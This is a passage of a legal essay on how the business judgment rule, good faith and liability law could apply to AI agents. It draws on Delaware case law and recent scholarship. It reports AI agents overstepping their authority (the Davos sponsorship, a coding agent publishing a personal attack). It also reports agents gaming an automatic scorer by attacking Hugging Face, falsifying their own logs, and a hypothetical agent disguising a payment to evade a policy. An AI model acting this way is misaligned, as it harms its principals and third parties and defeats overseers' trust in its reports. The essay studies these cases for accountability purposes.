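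Even if a probe can predict something from a model's internal states, the model may not have used that information. Researchers can test whether it did by altering those states while the model is writing and seeing what changes, a technique called steering. When Huang and colleagues steered two models, the link between sticking to one theory and answering correctly grew stronger in one and disappeared in the other. An auditor who wanted to know whether the purchasing agent was deferring to the manager couldn't rely on a probe's prediction alone either, and would need direct access to the model, which usually only the developer can give if the model is commercial.

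## Good faith when the decision-maker is an AI

Logs, re-runs and probes can help a reviewer work out what influenced an agent's choice. But under the business judgment rule, even a careful decision gets no protection if the directors made it in bad faith. To apply this condition to the purchasing agent, a reviewer would have to ask whether it was honestly trying to serve the manufacturer, and that question may not make sense for a machine.

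### Carelessness and bad faith

Delaware's fullest account of good faith comes from the litigation over Michael Ovitz's severance pay at Disney. H2O's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* calls it the closest the state's courts have come since *Van Gorkom* to making disinterested directors pay damages after a trial. Cadwalader's *The Disney Decision* (2005) reports that the trial judge found every director had acted "in good faith and with honesty of purpose". On appeal, the shareholders argued, among other things, that directors act in bad faith if they make an important decision without adequate information and deliberation.

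The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument in June 2006. The court said that a director who means to harm the company is plainly acting in bad faith, but one who is grossly negligent and means no harm is not. The difficult case in between is a director who knows her duty and deliberately ignores it, without wishing the company harm or gaining anything herself. The court held that this "conscious disregard for one's responsibilities" is also bad faith. Its examples include intending to break the law and failing to act despite a known duty to act.

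The court relied heavily on what Delaware's legislature had already decided. The charter clauses adopted after *Van Gorkom* don't cover bad faith, and neither does the statute that lets companies reimburse directors' legal costs. If every grossly careless decision counted as bad faith, both protections would be worthless. The court accepted that gross carelessness and bad faith can occur together, as when a director who resents the company doesn't bother to inform himself, but he has then breached two separate duties.

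The *Disney* court left open whether a lack of good faith could by itself make a director liable, and answered five months later in *Stone v. Ritter*. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, and shareholders blamed the directors. The court held that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty, so a director can be disloyal without a conflict of interest. AmSouth's directors won because they had set up a reporting system, as *Caremark* requires, and nothing suggested that they had knowingly ignored its failures.

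The same distinction applies to the agent that bought the pump housings. Suppose the manufacturer's policy requires a credit report on any supplier that receives a deposit of more than $50,000. An agent that never opens the policy and pays the foundry $600,000 has been careless. Another agent opens the policy, skips the credit report, and enters the $600,000 as a "tooling fee" so that the rule won't apply. That looks much more like conscious disregard, even though the foundry, the price and the loss are the same.

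### Why courts presume that directors are honest

Shareholders who accuse directors of bad faith have to prove it. The *Disney* plaintiffs argued that they shouldn't bear this burden, but the court rejected their argument. Placing the burden on shareholders is reasonable if most directors are honest and the legal system has some way of exposing those who aren't.

Directors have several reasons to be honest. Most want to protect their reputations and be appointed to other boards. Shareholders can vote them out, and bad faith can cost them their savings. If a case goes to trial, they have to testify under oath and face cross-examination, and they risk prosecution for perjury if they lie.

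This testimony was important in *Disney* because the minutes included no document showing what Ovitz's stock options would be worth if the company dismissed him after a year. Raymond Watson, a member of the compensation committee, testified that he had shared spreadsheets with those figures. Two other members couldn't remember whether they had seen them. The trial judge attributed this to the years that had passed and believed Watson, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding.

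An AI agent has few of these reasons to be honest. It has no savings to lose and can't commit perjury. Its manufacturer can remove a bad agent, but the threat of removal doesn't deter misconduct beforehand. Since the agent can't remember the decision, the nearest thing to cross-examination is re-running the agent with altered facts. This is better than cross-examination in one respect, because a fresh copy doesn't remember its earlier answers and can't adjust new ones to match.

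The developer does have a reputation, customers, money and employees who can testify, but its honesty is only indirect evidence about the agent. A director who swears that she meant to serve the company is describing her own purpose, whereas an engineer who swears that the developer meant the agent to serve its customers may be telling the truth even if the agent learned to do something else. A single complaint about a foundry will also barely affect the reputation of a company whose models handle millions of tasks.

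### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a way to avoid asking whether an AI is honest. They start from the fact that many legal rules make liability depend on intent, which present AI agents don't have in the way people do. A firm might therefore escape liability by using an AI to do something that would make the firm liable if an employee did it on purpose.

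Their solution uses two techniques that courts already apply to people. A court can ascribe an intention, treating an AI as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor had in mind. Courts use objective standards in negligence cases, and in contract cases when they interpret someone's words as a reasonable person would have understood them.

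Ayres and Balkin would hold people and companies, never the AI itself, responsible for what an AI does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, and for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, for example, they think a court should ask whether the model's designers took reasonable precautions, as it would with a defective product. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model lied.

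Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes does examine what a human defendant was thinking. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness that his words were threatening. Without that requirement, people afraid of making a mistake might not say things they have a right to say. They argue that this reason doesn't apply to an AI, which has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into silence.

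They conclude that using an AI in place of a person should not lighten anyone's duty. A firm whose AI signs a contract can't object that it didn't know what the AI was doing. A company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work owes its clients the highest standard of care, and must train and maintain the system to meet it.

The argument is convincing for the agent, but the liability would fall on people, who can be scared. A deployer worried about lawsuits may restrict a useful agent too much. Ayres and Balkin accept a version of this point. They say defamation law should not chill useful innovation, and they think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid that.

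Their rule could also give a company a heavier duty for using an AI. Where the law requires proof that a human acted with knowledge or purpose, Ayres and Balkin would require reasonable care from whoever designs or uses the AI. Most Delaware directors pay damages only for disloyalty or bad faith, so a board that turned a decision over to an AI could become liable for ordinary negligence. The "highest care" they expect of fiduciaries is a standard of conduct, but Delaware's courts apply a much laxer standard when deciding whether directors are liable. A stricter rule for AI may still be justified, since an AI agent needs less protection than a director from being judged in hindsight and from financial ruin, but the principle that nobody should get a lighter duty by using an AI isn't enough to justify it.

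### Inferring purpose from behaviour

Gervais and Nay (2026) think in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can keep asking about intent because legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a farmer signed an agreement to sell his land and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

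Gervais and Nay therefore oppose giving an AI the status of a legal person, but they treat attribution as a separate question, which is whether the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, with a human or a company answering for it. A court could attribute purpose to the agent that invented the tooling fee without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

The court would look for the same signs of purpose that it looks for in people, such as persistence despite obstacles. Gervais and Nay tested this by asking an agent to build a small web server with a login system while they sabotaged its working environment. They made files inaccessible, removed software and corrupted settings partway through. In 50 trials, the agent never replaced its assigned goal, even when it gave up, and it almost never simply repeated a command that had failed. It also succeeded more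 often when all four types of sabotage happened together than when the sabotage was mild, apparently because it had to abandon its first approach completely.

Even with no change of goal in 50 trials, the true rate of change could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, persistence is evidence that an agent has a goal, but good faith depends on whose goal it is. An agent that steers orders towards a favoured supplier could be as persistent as a loyal one. *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, published by Nay's company, Norm Ai, reports that experts' "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models rose from 7.39 in 2024 to 9.48 in 2026, but a high score is no reason to trust a model.

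Lawyers could also abuse this approach. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* argues that stories about an AI's dispositions are easy to manipulate to support a desired legal conclusion. The developer of the purchasing agent might describe the tooling fee as the agent's own scheme, and the manufacturer might describe it as a predictable product of the agent's training.

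Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as denying that AI can have intentions, but the two positions are closer than that. Both hold people liable, and both allow a court to ascribe intent to a machine. They differ in what the court would learn by doing so. If the law presumes that an agent intended the foreseeable consequences, it treats the agent that ignored the policy and the agent that evaded it as having the same intent, because the risk to the deposit was equally foreseeable. A court can distinguish them only by evidence of how each behaved.

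### What a real record shows about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one person from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is perhaps the most detailed public attempt to establish why a group of AI agents did something they weren't supposed to do.

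Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal the answers. Among the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found signs of interest in the scorer in 97, in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. The scorer appeared to be the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

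METR cautioned that it had no time to check the classifications behind these figures in detail and that it often found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and seemed to hope they would find something useful.

The evidence about what the agents recognized is stronger. METR found that agents often wrote that their actions, or those of other agents, were unintended. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", noted that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. If a director had written this, a court could easily find conscious disregard. At least one agent refused to join, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. It found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

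An admission like this deserves more weight than a declaration of good intentions. Reasoning traces often leave out what influenced a choice, so an agent's silence about a bad motive is weak evidence that it had none. But when an agent acknowledges a limit in its trace and then crosses it, the reviewer doesn't have to trust a flattering account. Courts, too, are more willing to believe statements that damage the person who made them. But METR based its finding about awareness on samples of 10 to 30 records, which is enough to show that such admissions were common but not to establish their rate.

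The investigation had other weaknesses that would matter in court. The records were so long that METR had AI analysts do most of the reading. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled it. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR reported that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

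Some agents had falsified records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the records, though the cases it saw were small tests. Automatic logs are usually the most reliable evidence a reviewer has, but she can't assume that an agent can never alter them.

METR's review supports the claim that many agents pursued an end they had described as outside their task, but it doesn't show where their motives came from. The agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations. METR had no mandate to investigate the training.

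### Careful work for someone else's benefit

The agents in the Hugging Face incident did some things that would satisfy a checklist for care. They asked one another to audit their findings, kept backups, and sometimes waited for objections before acting. But they were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not chosen, and careful deliberation made them better at pursuing it.

A conflict of interest can have the same effect in ordinary purchasing. Suppose the company that supplies the purchasing agent earns a commission from some foundries. The agent could investigate every foundry thoroughly, compare several quotations, and still favour the foundries that pay commission whenever the choice is close. No single decision would look careless. The manufacturer could find the pattern by collecting 200 close choices between a foundry that pays commission and one that doesn't. If the agent were neutral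 and the choices were independent, it would pick the foundry that pays commission about 100 times, and the chance of it doing so 120 times or more would be about 0.3%.

Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that Ayres and Balkin assume an AI is performing fiduciary functions without explaining when fiduciary duties arise. Marks would decide whether they arise by looking at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. Where the duties apply, loyalty would bar kickbacks and self-dealing, and the deployer would be responsible and could not use standard terms of service to avoid that responsibility. A reviewer can enforce this ban without knowing the agent's purpose, because commissions appear in contracts and bank records.

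### Presuming good faith, proving it, or dropping it

The simplest option is to copy Delaware and presume that the agent acted in good faith until someone proves otherwise. The manufacturer might rebut the presumption in the tooling-fee case, since its own log shows that the agent opened the policy and then relabelled the payment. It would find it much harder to prove a bias towards foundries that pay commission, because the developer holds the contracts and the training records. Without the safeguards that apply to directors, the presumption would protect an agent simply because its good faith is hard to check.

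A reviewer could instead require the developer to prove the agent's good faith, much as German law makes directors prove they met their duties. This puts the burden on the party with the best evidence. The developer can disclose who pays it, what the agent's training rewarded, and how the agent behaved in tests where breaking a rule would have helped it succeed.

But tests can't prove that an agent will never disregard its instructions. An agent that places 2,400 orders a year could commit two or three violations annually even after 3,000 independent tests without one.

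Such proof is also expensive. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, as much as the careful agent's contract with the foundry cost the manufacturer. The Hugging Face incident was unusually large, so most reviews would cost far less. But METR didn't examine the agents' training, which a finding about their honesty might require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

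The remaining option is to drop good faith as a condition and rely on objective tests, as Ayres and Balkin's argument suggests. A reviewer would ask whether the agent stayed within its authority, obeyed the law, followed the manufacturer's policies, and had no conflicts of interest. Both agents that skipped the credit report would fail, and a court could decide who pays for the deposit without discussing what either agent intended.

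This seems the best choice for deciding liability, as long as the developer still has to disclose the payments it receives and what it rewarded in training. The developer can prove those facts without proving that its agent is honest.

The manufacturer also has to decide what to do with the agent, and objective tests leave out evidence that would help it decide. If the agent skipped the credit report because it never opened the policy, putting the policy in its instructions may solve the problem. If it read the policy and then invented a tooling fee, clearer instructions may only give it another rule to evade, and the manufacturer should stop letting it make payments.

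## What deference would protect and what it would hide

Only the manufacturer lost money, whether the purchasing agent overlooked the credit-report policy or evaded it. But many decisions harm other people, and the business judgment rule doesn't set the standard for those people's claims.

The rule limits what shareholders can claim from directors, for themselves or on the company's behalf. Shareholders chose to invest, and most can sell their shares. They can spread their money over many companies, they elect the board, and they share the profits when a risk succeeds.

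Suppose a haulage company's board decides, after careful study, to inspect its lorries' brakes once a year instead of twice. Then a lorry's brakes fail and it hits a pedestrian. The business judgment rule may protect the directors if their shareholders sue over the cost of the accident. But if the pedestrian sues the company for negligence, the court decides whether a yearly inspection was reasonable. It can consider the board's study as evidence but doesn't have to defer to it.

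The business judgment rule doesn't excuse illegal acts. Directors who intend to break the law act in bad faith, as the *Disney* court held, even if the profit is larger than any likely fine.

### Who bears the loss

A principal that uses an AI agent can be in much the same position as a shareholder. The manufacturer chose its purchasing agent, sets its spending limit, can replace it, and keeps what it saves. With 2,400 orders a year, it can also offset the loss on a bad order with gains from many good ones. If a reviewer excuses an order that was made carefully but went wrong, the cost falls on a firm that accepted such risks and profits from them on average.

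A private customer is often in a weaker position. Suppose a bank's agent pays rent at the last possible moment so that customers earn more interest. Customers may gain on average, but one who loses her flat because her payment arrived late can't offset that loss against anything. She probably agreed to the risk only by accepting standard terms she couldn't negotiate, and she has no vote on how the bank runs the agent.

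An agent may also take a risk that its principal never accepted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had asked for access, not a five-figure commitment, and even thorough research into the sponsorship would not have given the agent authority to make one. Deference therefore has to stop at the limits of the agent's authority.

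The argument from consent fails completely when the loss falls on an outsider. Suppose the purchasing agent can save $200,000 by ordering pump housings in a cheaper alloy, but the alloy adds a 5% chance that a housing will burst and injure a worker at a customer's plant, at a cost of $5 million. The expected harm is $250,000, more than the saving. If the manufacturer won't have to pay for the injury, the cheaper alloy is still its better choice, and a reviewer who asks only whether the agent served its principal will approve the order. If the manufacturer will have to pay, the safer alloy is the better choice, so the worker's right to compensation gives the manufacturer, and an agent that serves it well, a reason to count her injury.

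Deference would not protect decisions that break the law. Suppose the agent could sell surplus copper to a buyer the manufacturer is legally barred from dealing with. It expects a profit of $400,000 and a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, so the sale looks worth $300,000 on average. The arithmetic is correct, but the manufacturer had no right to make the sale and so couldn't authorize the agent to make it. Where the law is unclear, the agent can usually stop and ask, and a reviewer can fairly expect it to.

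### Whether the developer was careless

When an outsider sues, the court needs a different test. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends ordinary negligence as the main test for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI agents. The court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care in building, testing and releasing the model. Most legal scholars who have written on AI liability prefer a stricter test.

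His main argument concerns benefits that a developer can't charge for. Suppose a model answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The answers help many people, but one person uses them to harm himself. A developer that has to pay for every such harm, however careful it was, will make the model refuse far more often than is good for the public. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if giving the information was unjustified.

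Supporters of strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm regardless of fault, reply that governments can subsidize useful AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to block particular answers, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run. This answer is convincing for a model that gives information to the public, but less so for the purchasing agent, because the manufacturer keeps most of what the agent saves and can use the savings to pay for the injuries.

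A negligence test also shows why an agent's careful deliberation can't settle who is liable. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible. The model looks it up in a database that its developer supplied, finds that it is, and says so. The mushroom is poisonous. The model may have done everything that a careful adviser with that database would do, but the developer should still presumptively be liable if it was careless in supplying the database. (American free-speech law might protect it in such a case.)

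He also doubts that courts can reliably judge whether a model itself was careless. A model may produce a medical diagnosis without any intelligible reasoning for a court to assess. The court could instead compare the model's error rate with that of doctors, but once most doctors use the same model, the court would be comparing the model with itself.

Negligence law has a serious gap when an outsider loses only money. Suppose an agent defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. A developer that carelessly released the agent may owe the stranger nothing, because American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction, so the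 victim wouldn't need an expert to explain what went wrong inside the company.

### The care expected of an agent

The law of agency offers a closer model for a dispute between the manufacturer and the supplier of its agent. A human agent normally owes the principal the care, competence and diligence that agents usually show in similar circumstances. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse AI agents. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask permission, or whether it may delegate work to other agents.

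A standard based on similar agents can fill such gaps with custom, much as a human broker knows from the customs of the trade when to telephone the client. This standard has the advantage of adapting to the task, but AI agents don't yet have settled customs, and it is unclear which agents count as similar. Ramakrishnan asks whether the comparison should cover agents with the same design, the same computing power or the same kind of job, and finds no principled answer. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

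Yao avoids comparing agents by looking at how the developer designed the system. His "Reasonable Agent" standard has four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk act and gets confirmation before doing it. High-risk acts are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, matter financially or have legal consequences.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when someone might rely on its advice.
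- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

In the Davos case, a court would ask whether the system had a spending cap or a confirmation step. If it had neither, the court could find the developer or deployer liable. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts. If the logs were missing or self-serving, the court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

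A judge can find out whether a confirmation step exists more easily than whether a model reasoned well, which is the advantage of judging the process. But the existence of a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. A purchasing manager who has to approve 40 requests a day may soon approve them without reading. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations and that nobody has tested whether the standard improves their decisions.

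### Compensation without fault

Under strict liability, compensation doesn't depend on how well the agent deliberated. According to Yao, David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses. Later work edited by Phillip Morgan also centres liability on defects in the system and the allocation of risk. Injured people would not have to reconstruct what happened inside a system they never agreed to use. The firm that profits from the activity would pay for its accidents, and if it couldn't afford to, that would suggest the activity did more harm than good.

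A firm can owe compensation even when its decision was right. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (Minnesota, 1910), a ship's crew kept the vessel tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it repeatedly against the dock. The court thought the crew had acted prudently, since they could have lost the ship by casting off. The ship's owner still had to pay for the damage because it had saved its own property at the dock owner's expense. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that reroutes a chemical shipment away from a flood and knowingly damages a farmer's field. The deployer can compensate the farmer without changing the agent.

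The difficulty with strict liability is greatest for disasters whose damage no firm could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, which leave a 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% chance of disaster. The table shows what follows from his figures under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

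| Programme | Cost | Developer's expected loss from disaster | Total for the developer | Total including all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer because it can't lose more than it owns. A negligence rule can improve on this. If courts require the advanced programme, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and avoids liability, while the basic programme would cost it $60 million.

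Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive programme too. On these figures, it wouldn't do so for a developer that cares only about expected cost, because $200 million is far more than $60 million. Neither rule is enough for harm on that scale, which supports his conclusion that regulators need to check developers' precautions before a disaster.

For ordinary injuries, which the firm can pay for or insure against, strict liability seems fairer to strangers who gain nothing from the agent's work. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is stronger when the developer provides something useful to the public but can't charge for most of its value.

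### What a complete file proves

A reviewer who defers relies on evidence of good procedure, and people can produce that evidence without deciding any better. *Van Gorkom* didn't require an outside valuation, but boards that sell a company now routinely buy a fairness opinion. The bank that writes it may also be advising on the deal and may earn much of its fee only if the deal closes. *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?* (Kisgen, Qian and Song, 2009) found that these opinions made no measurable difference to deal outcomes when the seller obtained them. Buyers who obtained one paid lower premiums, though investors reacted less favourably to the announcement. The finding on sellers gives little reason to think that fairness opinions have improved decisions like the one Trans Union's board made in *Van Gorkom*.

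In *Proceduralism*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, the law professor Dalia Mitchell offers a historical explanation. For about fifty years before the 1980s, courts deferred to directors because they trusted managers' expertise. Then a wave of hostile takeovers led the Delaware Supreme Court to examine directors' conduct more closely. In the following years the Court of Chancery, under William Allen, offered boards a set of procedures, such as approval by disinterested directors or by shareholders. A board that followed them got the rule's protection whether or not shareholders received a fair price.

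According to Mitchell, courts stopped trusting directors as experts and began treating them as people who could learn to follow prescribed steps. She says this also brought more lawyers into the boardroom and narrowed executives' attention to procedure. Her evidence comes from court judgments and oral histories, so it shows more about what courts came to reward than about whether companies made worse decisions. Delaware's 2025 amendments fit this pattern because they let approved procedures block court review even of some conflicted deals.

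Similar problems arise in compliance, where firms set up codes, training and hotlines to prevent misconduct. Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that there was little evidence these programmes work, and that they might largely be for show while reducing a firm's liability. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues, found that judges in federal employment discrimination cases increasingly deferred to employers' policies and grievance procedures without examining whether these worked. An employer could therefore gain from a procedure that did nothing for its employees.

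AI makes this problem worse because it can write a complete file with almost no effort from the decision-maker. A complete file is good evidence of care only if careless people seldom produce one. Suppose 10% of decision-makers are careless, and 90% of the careful ones but only 20% of the careless ones produce complete files. A reviewer who sees a complete file can lower her estimate of the chance of carelessness from 10% to about 2.4%. Now suppose AI writes the files, and 99% of the careful decision-makers and 97% of the careless ones have complete files. The reviewer can then lower her estimate only to about 9.8%, so a complete file is almost no evidence of care.

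Investigating properly is also cheap for an AI. The careful agent's whole investigation of the foundry cost $6, so an agent has little reason to fake the work to save money. But it may still learn to fake it if training rewards reasons that look good. The reviewer should therefore give more weight to evidence that the agent can't produce on its own, such as a credit agency's dated invoice or the smaller deposit that the foundry accepted.

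### Faults that no single decision shows

Some faults don't appear in any one file, even an honest one. Suppose training has led the purchasing agent to underestimate by half the risk that a supplier will fail, so that it estimates 3% when the true figure is 6%. Either number may look reasonable for a particular supplier, so a reviewer who examines one contract will probably accept the agent's estimate. But over 1,000 similar contracts, about 60 suppliers will fail instead of the predicted 30, which is too large a gap to blame on luck if the failures are independent.

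Other faults arise between systems. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user's conversation with one model shows that she is probably suicidal. A week later she asks a different model on the same website about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model has no access to the earlier conversation, so its answer may look reasonable by itself. The relevant question is whether the developer could and should have noticed the warning and made all its models act on it. A reviewer who examined only the second model's deliberation would miss that question.

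Deference to individual decisions could protect a developer from blame for a faulty product, because each decision looks defensible on its own. The manufacturer also needs to review the whole system by comparing the agent's estimates with results and checking how information passes between its agents.

### Why procedure is still worth having

A procedure can improve a decision even when people adopt it to protect themselves. Disney's directors may have wanted a defensible record, but their pay consultant still found a possible flaw in Ovitz's contract, and someone had to answer him. A confirmation step would have let Heyneman refuse the sponsorship, whatever the developer's reason for adding the step.

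Procedures also leave evidence for people who sue. Ramakrishnan cites research in which private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls. In the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used OpenAI's chatbot, the plaintiffs allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. When a company has a safety plan, plaintiffs can compare it with what the company did. Without a plan, they would have less evidence, unless the law treated the absence of one as a fault.

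The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage firms from looking for problems or recording them. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the most troubling effects of liability, because society depends on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own systems. Limited deference might help. If a reviewer counts a recorded doubt in the agent's favour when the agent acted on it, developers have less reason to produce agents that never express doubt. Irwin Russell's written warning about Ovitz's pay similarly became evidence that Disney's board had deliberated.

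### Checking the decision as well as the file

An absurd decision can be fully documented, so a reviewer who defers to the process still needs to check that the decision meets a minimum standard of rationality. For directors, this check depends partly on whether they can explain their decision, which the managers in *Selheimer* couldn't do. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so a reviewer should test an AI agent's decision itself rather than its explanation.

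One way is to ask whether any estimate the evidence could support would make the choice at least as good for the principal as an obvious alternative. With the full $600,000 deposit, the foundry contract saved $180,000 if the foundry survived and cost $900,000 more if it failed, so it was worth signing if the chance of failure was below 180 / (180 + 900), or about 17%. The decision passes if the evidence on 3 March supported estimates from 4% to 20%, because some of those estimates justify signing. It fails if the evidence supported only estimates between 30% and 50%, even if the agent read many documents.

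A full review of the merits is stricter because it uses the best estimate instead of the most favourable one. If the evidence supported a range of 4% to 20% but the best estimate was 18%, the contract would pass the floor but fail the full review. A reviewer who doesn't know the result can apply this stricter test more safely than a judge can, at least to decisions important enough to justify the effort.

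### A graded scheme

These distinctions suggest matching the degree of deference to the kind of decision. Here deference means that a loss doesn't count against the agent or its supplier if the conditions are met. The manufacturer can still study the decision to improve the agent.

| Kind of decision | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Easy to reverse or small for the principal, within the agent's authority, with no one else at risk | Checks the information, the alternatives and the rationality floor, then defers |
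| Costly to reverse, large for the principal, or profitable for the developer or supplier | Also judges whether the choice was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and requires whoever supplied the agent to justify it |
| Outside a legal limit, or likely to cause irreversible harm to others | Gives no deference, however careful the deliberation |

Parts of this scheme come from existing law and scholarship. Under corporate law, courts already do not defer to decisions to act illegally, and other rules cover injuries to outsiders. The idea of a closer review when someone's interests may distort a decision comes from Delaware's enhanced scrutiny, and the burden of proof comes from German law. The focus on irreversible and legally consequential acts comes from Yao, though he uses it to decide when an agent must ask for confirmation. Langenbucher's matrix also varies scrutiny with the subject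 of a decision. Combining these ideas into one scale for AI agents, and measuring the stakes against the principal's wealth, is an inference that no court has tested.

An order for $200 of screws belongs in the first row of the table. If the screws turn out to be the wrong length, the manufacturer can return them, and a closer review would cost more than the mistake. The copper contract is less clear. If the manufacturer could cancel for a 2% fee, the reviewer could treat it like the screws. If the manufacturer was bound for a year and copper was its largest expense, the agent's choice deserves a full review. The reviewer has to assess how large the possible loss appeared on the day of signing.

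The foundry contract needs the closer review because the manufacturer couldn't recover the deposit if the foundry failed. The careful agent passes because its terms made sense at the risk it had estimated, but the careless agent fails because it never checked the foundry, even though its contract had a positive expected value. If the agent's supplier earned a commission from the foundry, a much smaller order would need the same review, because many slightly biased choices can cost as much as one large mistake.

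Heyneman's agent doesn't qualify for deference because it exceeded its authority. Reaching that result under the scheme doesn't require deciding whether $31,000 is a large sum, which depends on who is paying.

One case of harm to an outsider dates from February 2026, when a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts and had not read this one before it appeared. If the agent had spent an hour researching the maintainer and weighing its words, the attack would have been more deliberate, and the extra care wouldn't have restored his reputation. The reviewer should ask why the system could publish claims about a real person without anyone's approval.

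Medical advice is the hardest case for the scheme. Suppose a chatbot that helps people understand their symptoms suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. The harm is irreversible, so the chatbot gets no deference. But if the lack of deference meant the developer always had to pay damages, it might withdraw a service that saves more people than it harms, as Ramakrishnan fears.

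Courts can refuse deference without imposing strict liability. The business judgment rule doesn't protect doctors. A court hearing a malpractice claim examines the treatment itself against professional standards, and a competent doctor can be wrong without being liable. A court could likewise examine whether the developer of a medical chatbot tested it properly, warned users about its limits and made it send urgent cases to a hospital. The developer might win on those grounds, but not merely by showing that the chatbot had analyzed the symptoms at length.
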